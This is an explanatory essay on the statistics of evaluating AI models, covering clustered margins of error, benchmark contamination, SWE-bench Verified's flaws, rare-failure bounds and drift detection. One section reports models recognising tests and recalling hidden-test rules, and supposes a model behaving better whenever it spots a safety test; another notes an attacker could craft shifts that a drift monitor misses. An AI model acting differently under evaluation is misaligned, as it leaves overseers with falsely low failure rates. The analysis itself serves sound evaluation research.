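| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,030 |
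| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,890 |

For DROP, the 95% margin of error grows from 0.9 to 2.6 points. The correction is small for RACE-H, which has only about three questions per passage. Miller concludes that the intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading tests are probably too narrow.

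A comparison between two models can be more precise than either score, because both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. Miller therefore recommends calculating the standard error from the difference between the two models' scores on each question. If each model's score has a standard error of 1.3 points and their results correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 1.3 points, compared with 1.8 if they had answered separate sets of questions.

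Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers on testing language systems and traced warnings about violated independence back to 1998. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that corrects for this problem by calculating clustered errors from a table of test results. It attributes the threefold increase to asking a model the same question repeatedly, but Miller's threefold figure came from questions that share a passage.

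Programming tests have much larger groups. SWE-bench contains 2,294 tasks from 12 codebases, each asking a model to fix a reported problem in real software. Epoch AI counts 850 tasks from one codebase, the web framework Django. In SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of 500 tasks, Django supplies over 40%, according to Raykar (2025). If a model's results within each codebase were perfectly correlated, the effective sample size of those 500 tasks would be about five, even if the other 11 codebases supplied equal numbers of tasks. The real correlation is surely lower, but 12 groups are too few to estimate it well. An estimate of how a model will do on a company's own code therefore has a much wider margin of error than 500 independent tasks would give.

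### Two kinds of accuracy

A margin of error also depends on which accuracy the developers want to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two kinds. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected score on the exact questions in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy is its expected score on the wider set of similar questions.

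The two would be equal only if the benchmark were exactly as hard as that universe of questions. They also have different margins of error, because language models usually generate their words partly at random and so can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Repeating a question averages out this randomness but doesn't measure how the model would do on other questions.

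Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, and a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across them. Miller calculates that the differences between questions then contribute 1/12 to the variance of a single score, and luck on the answer contributes 1/6. With K answers per question,

variance for benchmark accuracy = (1/6)/(200K)

variance for generalised accuracy = (1/12)/200 + (1/6)/(200K)

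| Answers per question | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 points | 6.9 points |
| 10 | 1.8 points | 4.4 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.0 points |

With ten answers per question, a lead of 4 points could therefore be solid evidence that one model is better on these 200 questions but weak evidence that it is better on similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, notes that some pairs of the 22 models tested differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

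The guidance also recommends a regression model that estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. This gives narrower margins of error if its assumptions hold, and it can separate random variation in a model's answers to the same question from differences between questions. For example, the tested models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks. On the task about small tables, they were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. They were less consistent on each question when judging whether arguments are valid, so collecting more answers per question would help more on that task.

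Neither accuracy measures performance in real use. Miller describes the wider universe of questions as hypothetical and unseen, and nobody drew the benchmark from it. In effect, it is the set of questions the benchmark's makers might have written instead. A margin of error for generalised accuracy accounts for chance in which questions they wrote, but not for the difference in distribution between the questions they might write and the ones users will ask.

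### Test questions in the training text

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where people post benchmark questions with their answers. The most direct way to find this contamination is to search the training text for the questions. OpenAI checked its early model GPT-3 by looking for runs of 13 words or word fragments that appeared in both the benchmark and the training text. Outsiders can rarely run such a search because most companies keep their training text private, and the search misses reworded questions.

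Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such searches miss. They searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for examples that set the same task as a test question in different words. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in a test from the competition site CodeForces and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the matching pairs. Some of this overlap would exist even if nobody had published the tests, since one MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, and many programmers have written a function that does this.

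Such overlap can raise scores even on questions that have no copy in training. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. These made up about 4 in every 10,000 training examples, which was their estimate of how often such rewordings occur naturally. Accuracy on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points. In their experiments, such gains mostly did not extend to related benchmarks, so the models had apparently learned something specific to the test. This evidence is weaker for MuSR, because the related benchmark was so hard that the model scored close to chance on it.

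Without access to the training text, researchers have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. One method relies on exchangeability. If the order of questions in a benchmark file is arbitrary and the model has never trained on the file, it should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. A researcher can compare the published order with 99 random shuffles. For a model that has not trained on the file, the published order has only a 1% chance of being the most probable of the 100.

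A model's output is sometimes much plainer evidence. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained further to follow instructions. It gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, often continued with other questions and answers from the same test, none of which were in its input. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of Python problems, including a spelling mistake in the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of the set.

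*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. Two of the others lost only 1.3 and 1.5 points. These losses could overstate how much contamination raised the scores, because a model might have solved some of the reproduced questions anyway, or understate it, because a model may also benefit from questions it has seen but can't recite in full.

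### How much does contamination raise scores?

An experiment can measure the effect directly by controlling what a model is trained on. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared versions of one model with different further training. Training on 15,000 clean examples gave an average accuracy of 42.5% on six benchmarks. Replacing a third of those examples with three copies of the benchmarks raised the average to 53.3%. Training on 1.2 million clean examples instead gave 61.2%, so contaminating the small set raised accuracy more than half as much as using about 80 times as many clean examples.

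*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measures how much training on private records helps a model with tasks it could otherwise only guess at. Singh wrote 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible values to fill in, and made the right value depend on a record that nobody could deduce from the task. Singh then trained one copy of each model on the records for half the tasks and another copy on the rest, and tested both copies on all the tasks. Training on a task's record raised accuracy on that task by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and programming language, from the roughly 25% expected from guessing. The gain was nearly the same after Singh reworded the tasks. Each model answered every task 16 times, and Singh calculated the margins of error with the task as the independent unit, as Miller recommends.

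Contamination can raise models' scores without changing their ranking if it affects them all about equally. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 models' results on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. To check that their method could detect contamination, they applied it to models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. Those models scored 18.7 points higher on the original questions than on the reworded ones, after adjusting for the difference in difficulty.

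Those 47 models, which include Llama 2 and its contemporaries, are several years old. ERNIE's fall from first place to last shows that a ranking can depend heavily on contamination when one model has trained on far more of the test than the others. Xiao and Cheng's method also missed a model that had trained on the reworded questions, and they detected it only by comparing its results with those on newly written questions.

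### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and other companies soon used it to report progress in programming. Each task gives the model a problem report and the code as it was before a human fixed it. The model's fix has to pass hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

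Part of the reason was faulty grading. OpenAI had experienced engineers check 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some hidden tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, and others checked for features that were not in the problem report. These 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that could pass none of them would score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for honest improvement.

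Contamination can let a model solve tasks despite such faults. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which accounted for 6.2 points of its score. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem report did not clearly ask for. The model recalled from Django's release notes that version 4.1 had introduced it. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem report. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

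Passing the tests also isn't quite what users want. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four people who maintain software in the benchmark to review 296 AI-written fixes, and they would reject many that pass. Some of these rejections reflect strict or inconsistent reviewing, since the reviewers approved only 68% of the human fixes that the projects had adopted.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found less contamination. Another approach is to test models on data their developers can't see, as a NIST programme started doing in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. This secrecy protects the test from contamination, but the test still isn't a sample of real use, because researchers and other experts contribute the data.

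### Can a used test set still measure anything?

Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, asks what an evaluator can learn if the model may have trained on every test question. Suppose the evaluator has n questions drawn from the target distribution and sees only the model's answers to them. In the worst case, the model has memorised the correct answers to those n questions and gets every other question wrong. It scores 100%, but its true accuracy is only the fraction of future questions that repeat one of the n.

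If a short list of questions makes up nearly all use, that share is large and the score is still informative. Talwar proves that evaluation is possible in this setting only when the distribution is close to one with few possible inputs. Let aₜ be the largest share of use that can remain outside the best list of t inputs. The faster aₜ falls as t grows, the fewer test cases the evaluator needs.

Talwar gives the example of English words. In a collection of 4.2 billion words from Reddit, the 10,000 most common account for almost 93% of all occurrences. A text-to-speech program that can pronounce those 10,000 words will be right on almost 93% of the words in similar text, even if it trained on all 10,000. Similarly, many passengers will ask a transit agency's chatbot what a monthly pass costs, so the chatbot's test should include that question even if it appears all over the internet.

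General-purpose chatbots are harder to fit into this theory. Talwar cites a finding that more than 30% of ChatGPT prompts fall into just 66 tasks. But each task covers countless different prompts, and a model that has memorised an answer to one may still answer another badly. An evaluator who counts tasks instead of prompts has to assume the model does about equally well on every prompt within a task.

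Talwar shows that new questions can help even when nobody knows their answers. Suppose a model is meant to compute a function f for which f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). To check its answer for x, the evaluator picks a random r, asks the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts the second answer from the first. If the model is right on most inputs, the result is probably the correct f(x), even if the model's original answer for x was wrong. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no such structure.

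### No failures in 10,000 trials

Safety tests look for failures that should be very rare, such as a model helping someone to build a weapon. Suppose a model fails with probability p, and its developers run n i.i.d. trials from the target distribution. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the largest failure rate that the clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

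p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the developers can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. This bound is far tighter than Hoeffding's margin of 1.4 percentage points, but if people use the model a million times a day, it still allows up to 300 failures a day. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses would fail about 100 times a day and still have a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 trials. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developers would need about three million trials without a failure.

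All this assumes ideal sampling. If the 10,000 trials are really 500 prompts with 20 attempts at each, the effective sample size could be as low as 500. The bound would then rise to 6 in 1,000, or 6,000 failures a day. The bound also doesn't hold if the developers find some failures, retrain the model to remove them and run the same prompts again, because the model then depends on the test prompts.

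The bound also doesn't hold when users' prompts come from a different distribution than the test prompts. Suppose 1% of users write in a language that the test left out, and the model fails on 5% of their prompts. This alone causes 500 failures a day, and more testing in the other languages would not reveal them. People who want harmful answers make the mismatch worse, since they keep trying new prompts until one works.

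### Tests drawn from real conversations

Developers can make a test more like real use by taking prompts from past conversations. The best-known public collection, WildChat, has a million conversations with ChatGPT. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) notes that the conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 and come from people who agreed to share them. WildChat is therefore a convenience sample, and people with something to hide were probably less likely to agree.

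Tests built from such records narrow the sample further. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) describes WildBench as using challenging prompts from WildChat. *Prosa* (2026) reports that Arena-Hard-Auto has 500 challenging prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. Hard prompts help distinguish good models, but a model's failure rate on them isn't its failure rate in ordinary use. These tests also grade answer quality, so they can't predict how often a model will do something unsafe.

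A company could draw prompts at random from its own records, run a new model on them before release, and later compare the failure rate with the one in actual use. The two rates could still differ because tasks change, as the three-month shift in Claude's use shows. Also, in a long conversation, the user's later messages respond to what the old model said, so replaying them to a new model doesn't reproduce the conversation the new model would have had.

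Models can also sometimes tell a test from real use. A test may match real requests in topic and difficulty but still contain small signs of being artificial, or the model may recognize it from training. While solving the Django task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that when the model Kimi K3.1 Pro was asked to list its instructions for 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of agent tasks, its answers for 34 of them included rules that exist only in the hidden tests. The previous version, Kimi K3, did so for six.

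These are programming tests, and a model can recall their rules without behaving differently because of them. But if a model did behave better whenever it recognised a safety test, its measured failure rate would be too low. Suppose it fails once in 1,000 real uses, recognises 90% of test prompts and never fails on those. The developers would then measure one failure in 10,000, and running more of the same trials would make them more confident in that wrong figure.

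## Can the i.i.d. assumption be checked, and does evaluation need it?

Data can show that the i.i.d. assumption is false, sometimes after a few dozen cases, but no data can show that it is true. Some researchers therefore want to restate the theory of evaluation without it, though each of their alternatives needs some other assumption to forecast results on new cases.

### Does the order carry information?

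I.i.d. cases are exchangeable, so their order carries no information. Suppose the X-ray classifier misreads only the five most recent of 20 new images. Five errors can be placed among 20 positions in 15,504 ways, all equally likely under exchangeability, so the chance that all five come last is 1 in 15,504. Seeing them there is strong evidence that something changed. For longer series, people run this kind of check, called a permutation test, by comparing the real order with a random selection of shuffled ones.

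A permutation test can detect only changes that affect its statistic, which here is the number of errors among the last five images. Cummings, Snorrason and Mueller (2023), in *Detecting Dataset Drift and Non-IID Sampling via k-Nearest Neighbors*, use a statistic that suits many kinds of data, including images and text once a model has converted them into numbers. They test whether cases that are close together in the file also tend to have similar features, as happens when the data drift or when neighbouring cases influence each other.

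### Betting against exchangeability

A hospital that monitors a classifier gets its cases one at a time and wants an alarm soon after something changes. A conformal test martingale provides this alarm through a running bet against exchangeability. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) explains the method.

Suppose the developers have 1,000 archive images and now receive images from the second hospital. They give every image a score, such as its average brightness. For each new image they calculate

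p = (number of images with a lower score + θ × number with the same score) / n

where n counts all the images so far, including the new one, and θ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the images are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any rank. Then p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and it is independent of the earlier values of p.

The developers start with a capital of 1 and, after each new image, multiply it by 1 + (p − 0.5). A p of 0.9 multiplies the capital by 1.4, and a p of 0.2 multiplies it by 0.7. The average factor is 1 under exchangeability, so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, capital in a fair game has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value. The developers can therefore raise an alarm at 100 with at most a 1% risk of a false alarm, however long they keep watching.

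If every image from the second hospital is brighter than every archive image, p stays above 0.98 for the first dozen new images. Each of them multiplies the capital by almost 1.5, and the twelfth takes it past 100. Developers usually don't know which way the scores will move, so Vovk and colleagues divide the capital between a bet on high values, a bet on low values and no bet, and keep moving a little of it among the three.

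The bets have to be on p, not on the raw data. *Betting on Moments* (2026) notes that a bettor who uses the full data can never gain anything if the bets are fair under every exchangeable distribution. For example, a bet on the next coin flip can't be fair both for a coin that lands heads 30% of the time and for one that does so 70% of the time, unless it pays nothing either way.

Vovk and colleagues tried the method on models that predict the quality ratings of white wines, then switched to red wines. How quickly the alarm came depended a lot on the score. When the score was the true rating minus a random forest's prediction, the capital passed 100 after a median of 70 red wines. With the absolute value of that difference, it took 222. When the score was the distance from each wine to the most similar white wine in the training set, it took 29. But this last score doesn't depend on the ratings,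 so it would have raised an alarm even if the model had predicted the ratings of red wines well.

Shuffling removes the evidence that such tests rely on. In *Testing randomness*, Vovk (2019) ran a similar bet on the 9,298 handwritten digits in the USPS dataset. The capital grew to 4.71 × 10¹⁸ when the digits were in their original order, but shrank to 0.0142 when they were randomly shuffled. A developer who downloads a benchmark in shuffled order therefore can't tell whether its cases drifted during collection.

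The loss of capital on the shuffled digits is also a practical weakness, because after a long stretch of i.i.d. data the bettor has to win back its losses before it can raise an alarm. Vovk's remedy is to compare the capital with its earlier low points, which limits how often false alarms occur but no longer limits the chance of ever having one.

### Telling test cases from cases in use

If the developers have unlabelled images from the second hospital, they can train a classifier to tell these from the test images. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes labelling one sample 0 and the other 1, shuffling them together, training on one part, and measuring accuracy on the rest. Liu and He did much the same with their image collections. According to *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), Kaggle contestants call the method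 adversarial validation and use it to find features that differ between the training data and the leaderboard data.

If the two samples come from the same distribution, the accuracy on n held-out cases is roughly normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n), as *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) explains. With 1,000 held-out images the standard deviation is 1.6 points, so an accuracy above 52.6% is significant at the 5% level.

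A harmful difference can easily stay below that threshold. Suppose 5% of the second hospital's images come from a scanner that the archive doesn't contain, and the rest look just like the archive. The best possible classifier recognises the new scanner and can only guess about everything else, so its expected accuracy is 52.5%, and the test misses the difference about half the time. But if the pneumonia model misreads every image from the new scanner, its error rises from 8% to 12.6%. Similarly, with CIFAR-10, one network could hardly tell the old images from the new ones, although another network's error more than doubled on the new ones.

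Checks also commonly flag harmless changes, because many differences between samples don't affect a model's errors. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for harmful changes, designed for models that classify table rows. The monitor briefly retrains the model to contradict its original predictions on a new batch while still classifying some labelled cases from the original data correctly. These aims conflict when the new batch is familiar, so the model gets worse on the labelled cases. The conflict is weaker on unfamiliar data, so the monitor raises an alarm if the loss on the labelled cases is unusually low.

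On 14 data sets, this monitor matched or beat other methods at detecting harmful changes and was less prone to false alarms on harmless ones. Its limit on false alarms assumes that batches of data are exchangeable when nothing has changed. The theorem guaranteeing that it will detect changes covers only very severe ones, and Nguyen and colleagues found that the theorem's condition held on none of the ten data sets they checked.

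### Why passing a test proves little

Each of these tests is designed to detect a particular kind of violation. In *Testing exchangeability*, Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) point out that exchangeability can be violated in too many ways for any one test to have good power against all of them. For example, if the first coin in a series has a different bias from all the others, the series isn't exchangeable, but a single flip of that coin can't reveal it. Ramdas and colleagues therefore choose a kind of violation in advance, such as each flip depending on the one before, and design a test that will eventually detect it.

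Some violations of the i.i.d. assumption can't be detected from the data. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, one that lands heads 30% of the time and another that does so 70% of the time, and flips it 10,000 times. The flips aren't independent, because each gives information about which coin was picked, and any two have a correlation of 0.16. The 10,000 flips estimate the average over both coins about as precisely as six independent flips would. Yet the record looks exactly like 10,000 independent flips of a single coin. Ramdas and colleagues conclude that testing i.i.d. against exchangeability is futile.

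The X-ray developers are in the same position. If hospitals differ in how hard their images are to read, all the images from one hospital share that hospital's difficulty. The archive can pass every test of independence and still contain almost no information about how the classifier's error varies between hospitals.

A test that reduces each case to a score will also miss any change that leaves the distribution of scores the same. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) simulated pairs of numbers x and y, both with mean 0, in which the best prediction of y is half of x. Each pair's score was how likely y was given x. When both means moved to 2, the bettor's capital grew beyond 10²⁵⁵. When the mean of x moved to 20 and the mean of y to 10, a far larger change, the capital kept shrinking. The best prediction of y was still half of x, so the scores looked the same as before.

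That change was harmless because the predictions of y stayed as good as before. In a second experiment, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, gave a classifier of handwritten digits handwritten letters instead, chosen so that the classifier was as confident about them as it had been about the digits. A test that used this confidence as its score did not detect the change, although a digit classifier is wrong about every letter. Such a closely matched change is unlikely to occur naturally, but an attacker who knows which score the test uses could create one.

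Adding scores catches more kinds of change but can't catch them all, because any finite record is consistent with many distributions. A rare disease can be missing from the archive by chance, so its absence there doesn't show that it is absent from the target. The record also stops at the present, so if the second hospital replaces its scanners next month, no test on this month's images can detect the change.

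### An idealisation that has to earn its place

On the standard view, machine learning researchers can still assume i.i.d. samples despite these problems, as long as the results are good enough, just as physicists assume frictionless surfaces in their calculations.

The i.i.d. assumption has worked much better where someone made it true by randomizing than where people only had reason to hope it was true. On Kaggle, where the cases had been divided at random, public and private scores agreed closely in most competitions, as the theory predicts. Recht and colleagues carefully followed ImageNet's procedure to build a new test set but could not draw from the same pool, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points.

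Nobody can prove the i.i.d. assumption, so Freiesleben and Zezulka suggest that researchers state the conclusion they want, list the conditions it needs, gather evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence. The X-ray developers might compare the two hospitals' scanners, referral rules and age mix, and find that the hospitals match for adults but not for children. They would then limit their claim to adults. Tests for drift help because if a test would probably have detected a plausible problem but didn't, that is some evidence that the problem is absent.

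### Counting draws from an urn

Höltgen and Williamson object to the idealisation itself when the cases are people. In their lending example, only three borrowers among millions have a certain combination of very high income and other favourable attributes, and two of the three defaulted. If the true distribution is the frequencies in the whole population, the true default probability for such borrowers is 2/3. No sensible bank wants its model to learn that figure, and a fourth borrower would change it to 1/2 or 3/4. The figure also depends on whether the population covers 10 years or 20, which the data can't settle.

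A defender could reply that the true distribution is a smoothed version of these frequencies, but someone would have to choose how to smooth them. Höltgen and Williamson argue that people construct such probabilities instead of discovering them. They accept data-generating distributions as a useful idealisation for roulette wheels and other gambling devices, and allow that many languages may also be stable enough for the idealisation to be useful.

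They then show that learning theory can do without such distributions. Put l + k labelled cases in an urn, draw l of them without replacement for training, and leave the other k. Consider a class of models with VC dimension h, which is the largest number of cases that the models can label in every possible way. If k is at least l and l is greater than 2/e, then

share of draws with a gap above e < 9 × [(2l)^h / h!] × exp(−e²l/4)

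A draw has a gap above e if at least one model in the class has an error rate on the remaining cases that differs from its training error by more than e. For example, a classifier that adds up four weighted measurements and compares the total with a threshold has h = 5. With 100,000 training cases and at least as many left in the urn, fewer than 1.8% of possible draws have a gap above 5 percentage points.

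The proof only requires counting the possible draws, as a small example shows. Suppose a fixed model is wrong on two of six cases, and someone draws three of the six as a test. There are 20 possible draws. In 12 of them, the test and the remaining cases contain one error each. In four, the test contains no errors, so the measured error is 0% and the error on the remaining cases is 67%. In the other four, the test contains both errors, so the measured error is 67% and the error on the remaining cases is 0%.

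These counts are correct however the images are drawn. But to say that a tester had a 20% chance of measuring 0%, we must also assume that all 20 draws were equally likely, as Höltgen and Williamson acknowledge. If a hospital hands over only its three clearest images, that may guarantee one of the four draws that give 0%. And if the urn contains next year's patients, nobody can draw from it at random, because only existing cases are available for testing.

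The urn version therefore still requires a random draw. But because it replaces an abstract distribution with a list of cases, developers have to say which patients, places and years their claim covers.

### Bounding the error without probability

Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, go further and leave out even the random draw. (Recht is one of the researchers who rebuilt ImageNet's test set.) They regard i.i.d. sampling from a fixed distribution as impossible to verify even in principle, and look for bounds that hold for any two data sets:

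error on new data ≤ error on old data + dissimilarity between the two

Their first theorem concerns models that fit the old data exactly. Many functions may do so, and the theorem takes the one with the smallest norm, written ‖f‖, which measures the size of a function much as length measures a vector. Call this function f_old, and call the smallest function that fits both the old and the new data f_all. If the functions form a Hilbert space, where lengths and angles behave as in ordinary geometry, then

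mean squared error of f_old on the new data ≤ D² × (‖f_all‖² − ‖f_old‖²)

D measures how much a function's values on the old inputs leave undetermined about its values on the new ones. It is the largest root-mean-square value that a function of norm 1 can have on the new inputs if it is zero on every old input.

The proof uses the difference between f_all and f_old, which is zero on every old input because both functions fit the old data. By the definition of D, the mean square of this difference on the new inputs is at most D² times its squared norm. Since f_all matches the new labels, the difference on the new inputs is the error of f_old. The difference is also at right angles to f_old, so its squared norm is ‖f_all‖² − ‖f_old‖² by Pythagoras's theorem.

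In a small example, the functions have the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and squared norm w₁² + w₂². The old data consist of one case with input (1, 0) and label 2, and the smallest function that fits it has weights (2, 0). A new case has input (0.6, 0.8) and label 2. The model predicts 1.2, so its squared error is 0.64. The functions of norm 1 that are zero on the old input have weights (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their values on the new input are 0.8 and −0.8, so D² is 0.64. Fitting both cases requires weights (2, 1), which raises the squared norm from 4 to 5. The bound is D² times this increase, or 0.64 × 1, which equals the squared error, as it always does for a single new case.

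If the new label had been 4, D² would still have been 0.64, but fitting both cases would have required weights (2, 3.5), and the error would have been 7.84. The developers can calculate D as soon as they have the new inputs, but the other factor, the size of f_all, depends on the new labels. Once they have those labels, they can measure the error directly. To use the theorem before then, they have to assume a limit on the size of f_all, which means assuming that one fairly simple function fits both the old and the new cases.

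Raginsky and Recht introduce probability at the end of their argument. If the cases are i.i.d., every input has norm at most R, and some function f* fits every possible case, then for at least one training set size up to n, the expected error is at most R²‖f*‖²/n. Adding a case never lowers the squared norm of the fitted function, and the total increase can't exceed ‖f*‖², so the average increase over n cases is at most ‖f*‖²/n. They need the i.i.d. assumption only to treat the next case as one more of the same kind.

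Their method doesn't recover PAC-Bayes bounds, which concern models drawn at random from a weighted collection. It also doesn't recover bounds that use the symmetry of exchangeable data, such as those with Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random labels. The first theorem doesn't apply to models with some error on their training data, though later theorems cover some of these models.

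### Comparing with the best model in hindsight

Online learning also assumes nothing about where the data come from. The learner predicts one case, finds out the answer, adjusts and moves on to the next. Its guarantee concerns regret:

regret = learner's average loss − average loss of the best single model in hindsight

Suppose the second hospital has ten classifiers to choose from. A standard method picks one at random for each image, favouring those with good records so far. With N classifiers, T images and losses between 0 and 1, its expected regret is at most √(ln N / (2T)). For ten classifiers and 10,000 images, this bound is 1.1 percentage points. The bound holds for any sequence of images, even if the scanners change halfway through.

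But the guarantee only compares the method's error with that of the best of the ten classifiers. If that classifier misreads 40% of the images, the hospital can expect an error of up to 41.1%. Höltgen and Williamson note that nobody can say how good predictions will be in absolute terms without some assumption about the future. The method also needs the correct diagnosis after each image, so it can't be used where outcomes stay unknown. Raginsky and Recht explain that regret can be converted into an ordinary bound on generalisation error, but this conversion assumes that the cases are i.i.d.

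Prediction sets, which list several possible labels instead of one, can have a similar guarantee. One method enlarges the sets after a miss and shrinks them after a success. For any sequence of cases, the sets then contain the right label at about the rate the user chose, such as 90%, in the long run. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits this method to Gibbs and Candès (2021). Reaching that rate doesn't by itself make the sets useful, because a system that lists every label nine times out of ten and none the tenth time also reaches 90%.

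### What can the developers claim before deployment?

The second hospital wants an error rate before it starts using the classifier. The table compares what each approach offers at that point. It uses the 8% measured on 10,000 X-rays and assumes, for simplicity, that each X-ray came from a different patient.

| Approach | What the developers can claim | What a forecast for the second hospital still needs |
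|---|---|---|
| I.i.d. sampling | An error between 6.6% and 9.4% on the distribution they sampled, with 95% confidence | The second hospital's patients come from that distribution |
| Urn | In at least 95% of possible draws, a test error within 1.4 points of the error on the whole urn | The draw was random, and the urn included the second hospital's patients |
| Dissimilarity | For models the theorem covers, a limit on the error in terms of D and the size of f_all | The new inputs, and a limit on the size of f_all |
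| Regret | An expected error at most 1.1 points above that of the best of ten classifiers, after 10,000 diagnosed cases | At least one of the ten will do well there |

Every row needs a premise about the second hospital's own patients to give that hospital a number. Nobody can make two hospitals share a distribution, or make a simple function fit both, but the second hospital can make its test set a random sample by listing last year's patients and drawing from the list at random. The urn's count is then a real probability, even if Höltgen and Williamson are right that no distribution lies behind the data. The result would still describe last year's patients, and using it for next year's would require a judgement about what is likely to change.

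## What can be done without a random sample of the target?

The surest remedy is to draw a small random sample of the target and use it only for testing. The training data can still come from anywhere, because the guarantee for a held-out test doesn't depend on how developers built the model. Without any random sample, they have to reweight the cases they have, calculate how large the error could be, or measure it after release.

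### A small sample for testing only

Suppose the second hospital took 100,000 chest X-rays last year. It numbers them, lets a computer pick 1,000 at random, and has radiologists label only those. Each X-ray has a 1 in 100 chance of selection. Wadoux and colleagues note that for a probability sample like this one, the tester needs to know the chance of selection only for the items that were selected.

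Known chances replace assumptions about the data. Write πⱼ for the chance that X-ray j enters the test, ℓⱼ for the classifier's loss on it, and Rⱼ for a number that is 1 if it enters and 0 if it doesn't. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator divides each loss by its chance:

estimated error = (1/N) × sum of Rⱼℓⱼ/πⱼ

Over repeated draws, Rⱼ averages πⱼ, so each term averages ℓⱼ, and the average of the estimate equals the average error over all N X-rays. The losses are fixed, so the only randomness is in which X-rays the computer picks. Having several X-rays from the same patient is not a problem if the computer picks X-rays one at a time. If it instead picks 50 patients and takes 20 X-rays of each, the design effect applies again.

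The images don't all need the same chance of being selected. Suppose 80,000 of the X-rays come from fixed scanners and 20,000 from portable ones, and the hospital draws 500 of each. The classifier misreads 30 of the fixed-scanner images (6%) and 130 of the portable ones (26%). The unweighted error is 16%, which is too high because portable images are overrepresented in the sample. Each fixed-scanner image had a 1 in 160 chance of being selected, so it stands for 160 images. Each portable image had a 1 in 40 chance, so it stands for 40. The weighted error is (30 × 160 + 130 × 40) / 100,000, or 10%.

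With equal numbers of images from each group, the 95% margin for the overall error is 1.8 points, about the same as for 1,000 images drawn without regard to scanner. But the margin for portable images alone shrinks from 6.1 points to 3.8. If the hospital cares only about the overall error, it can use Neyman allocation, which samples each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its losses. Here the sample would include about 316 portable images, and the margin would be 1.7 points. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) leaves out more complex designs because they improve little on this one when there are many groups.

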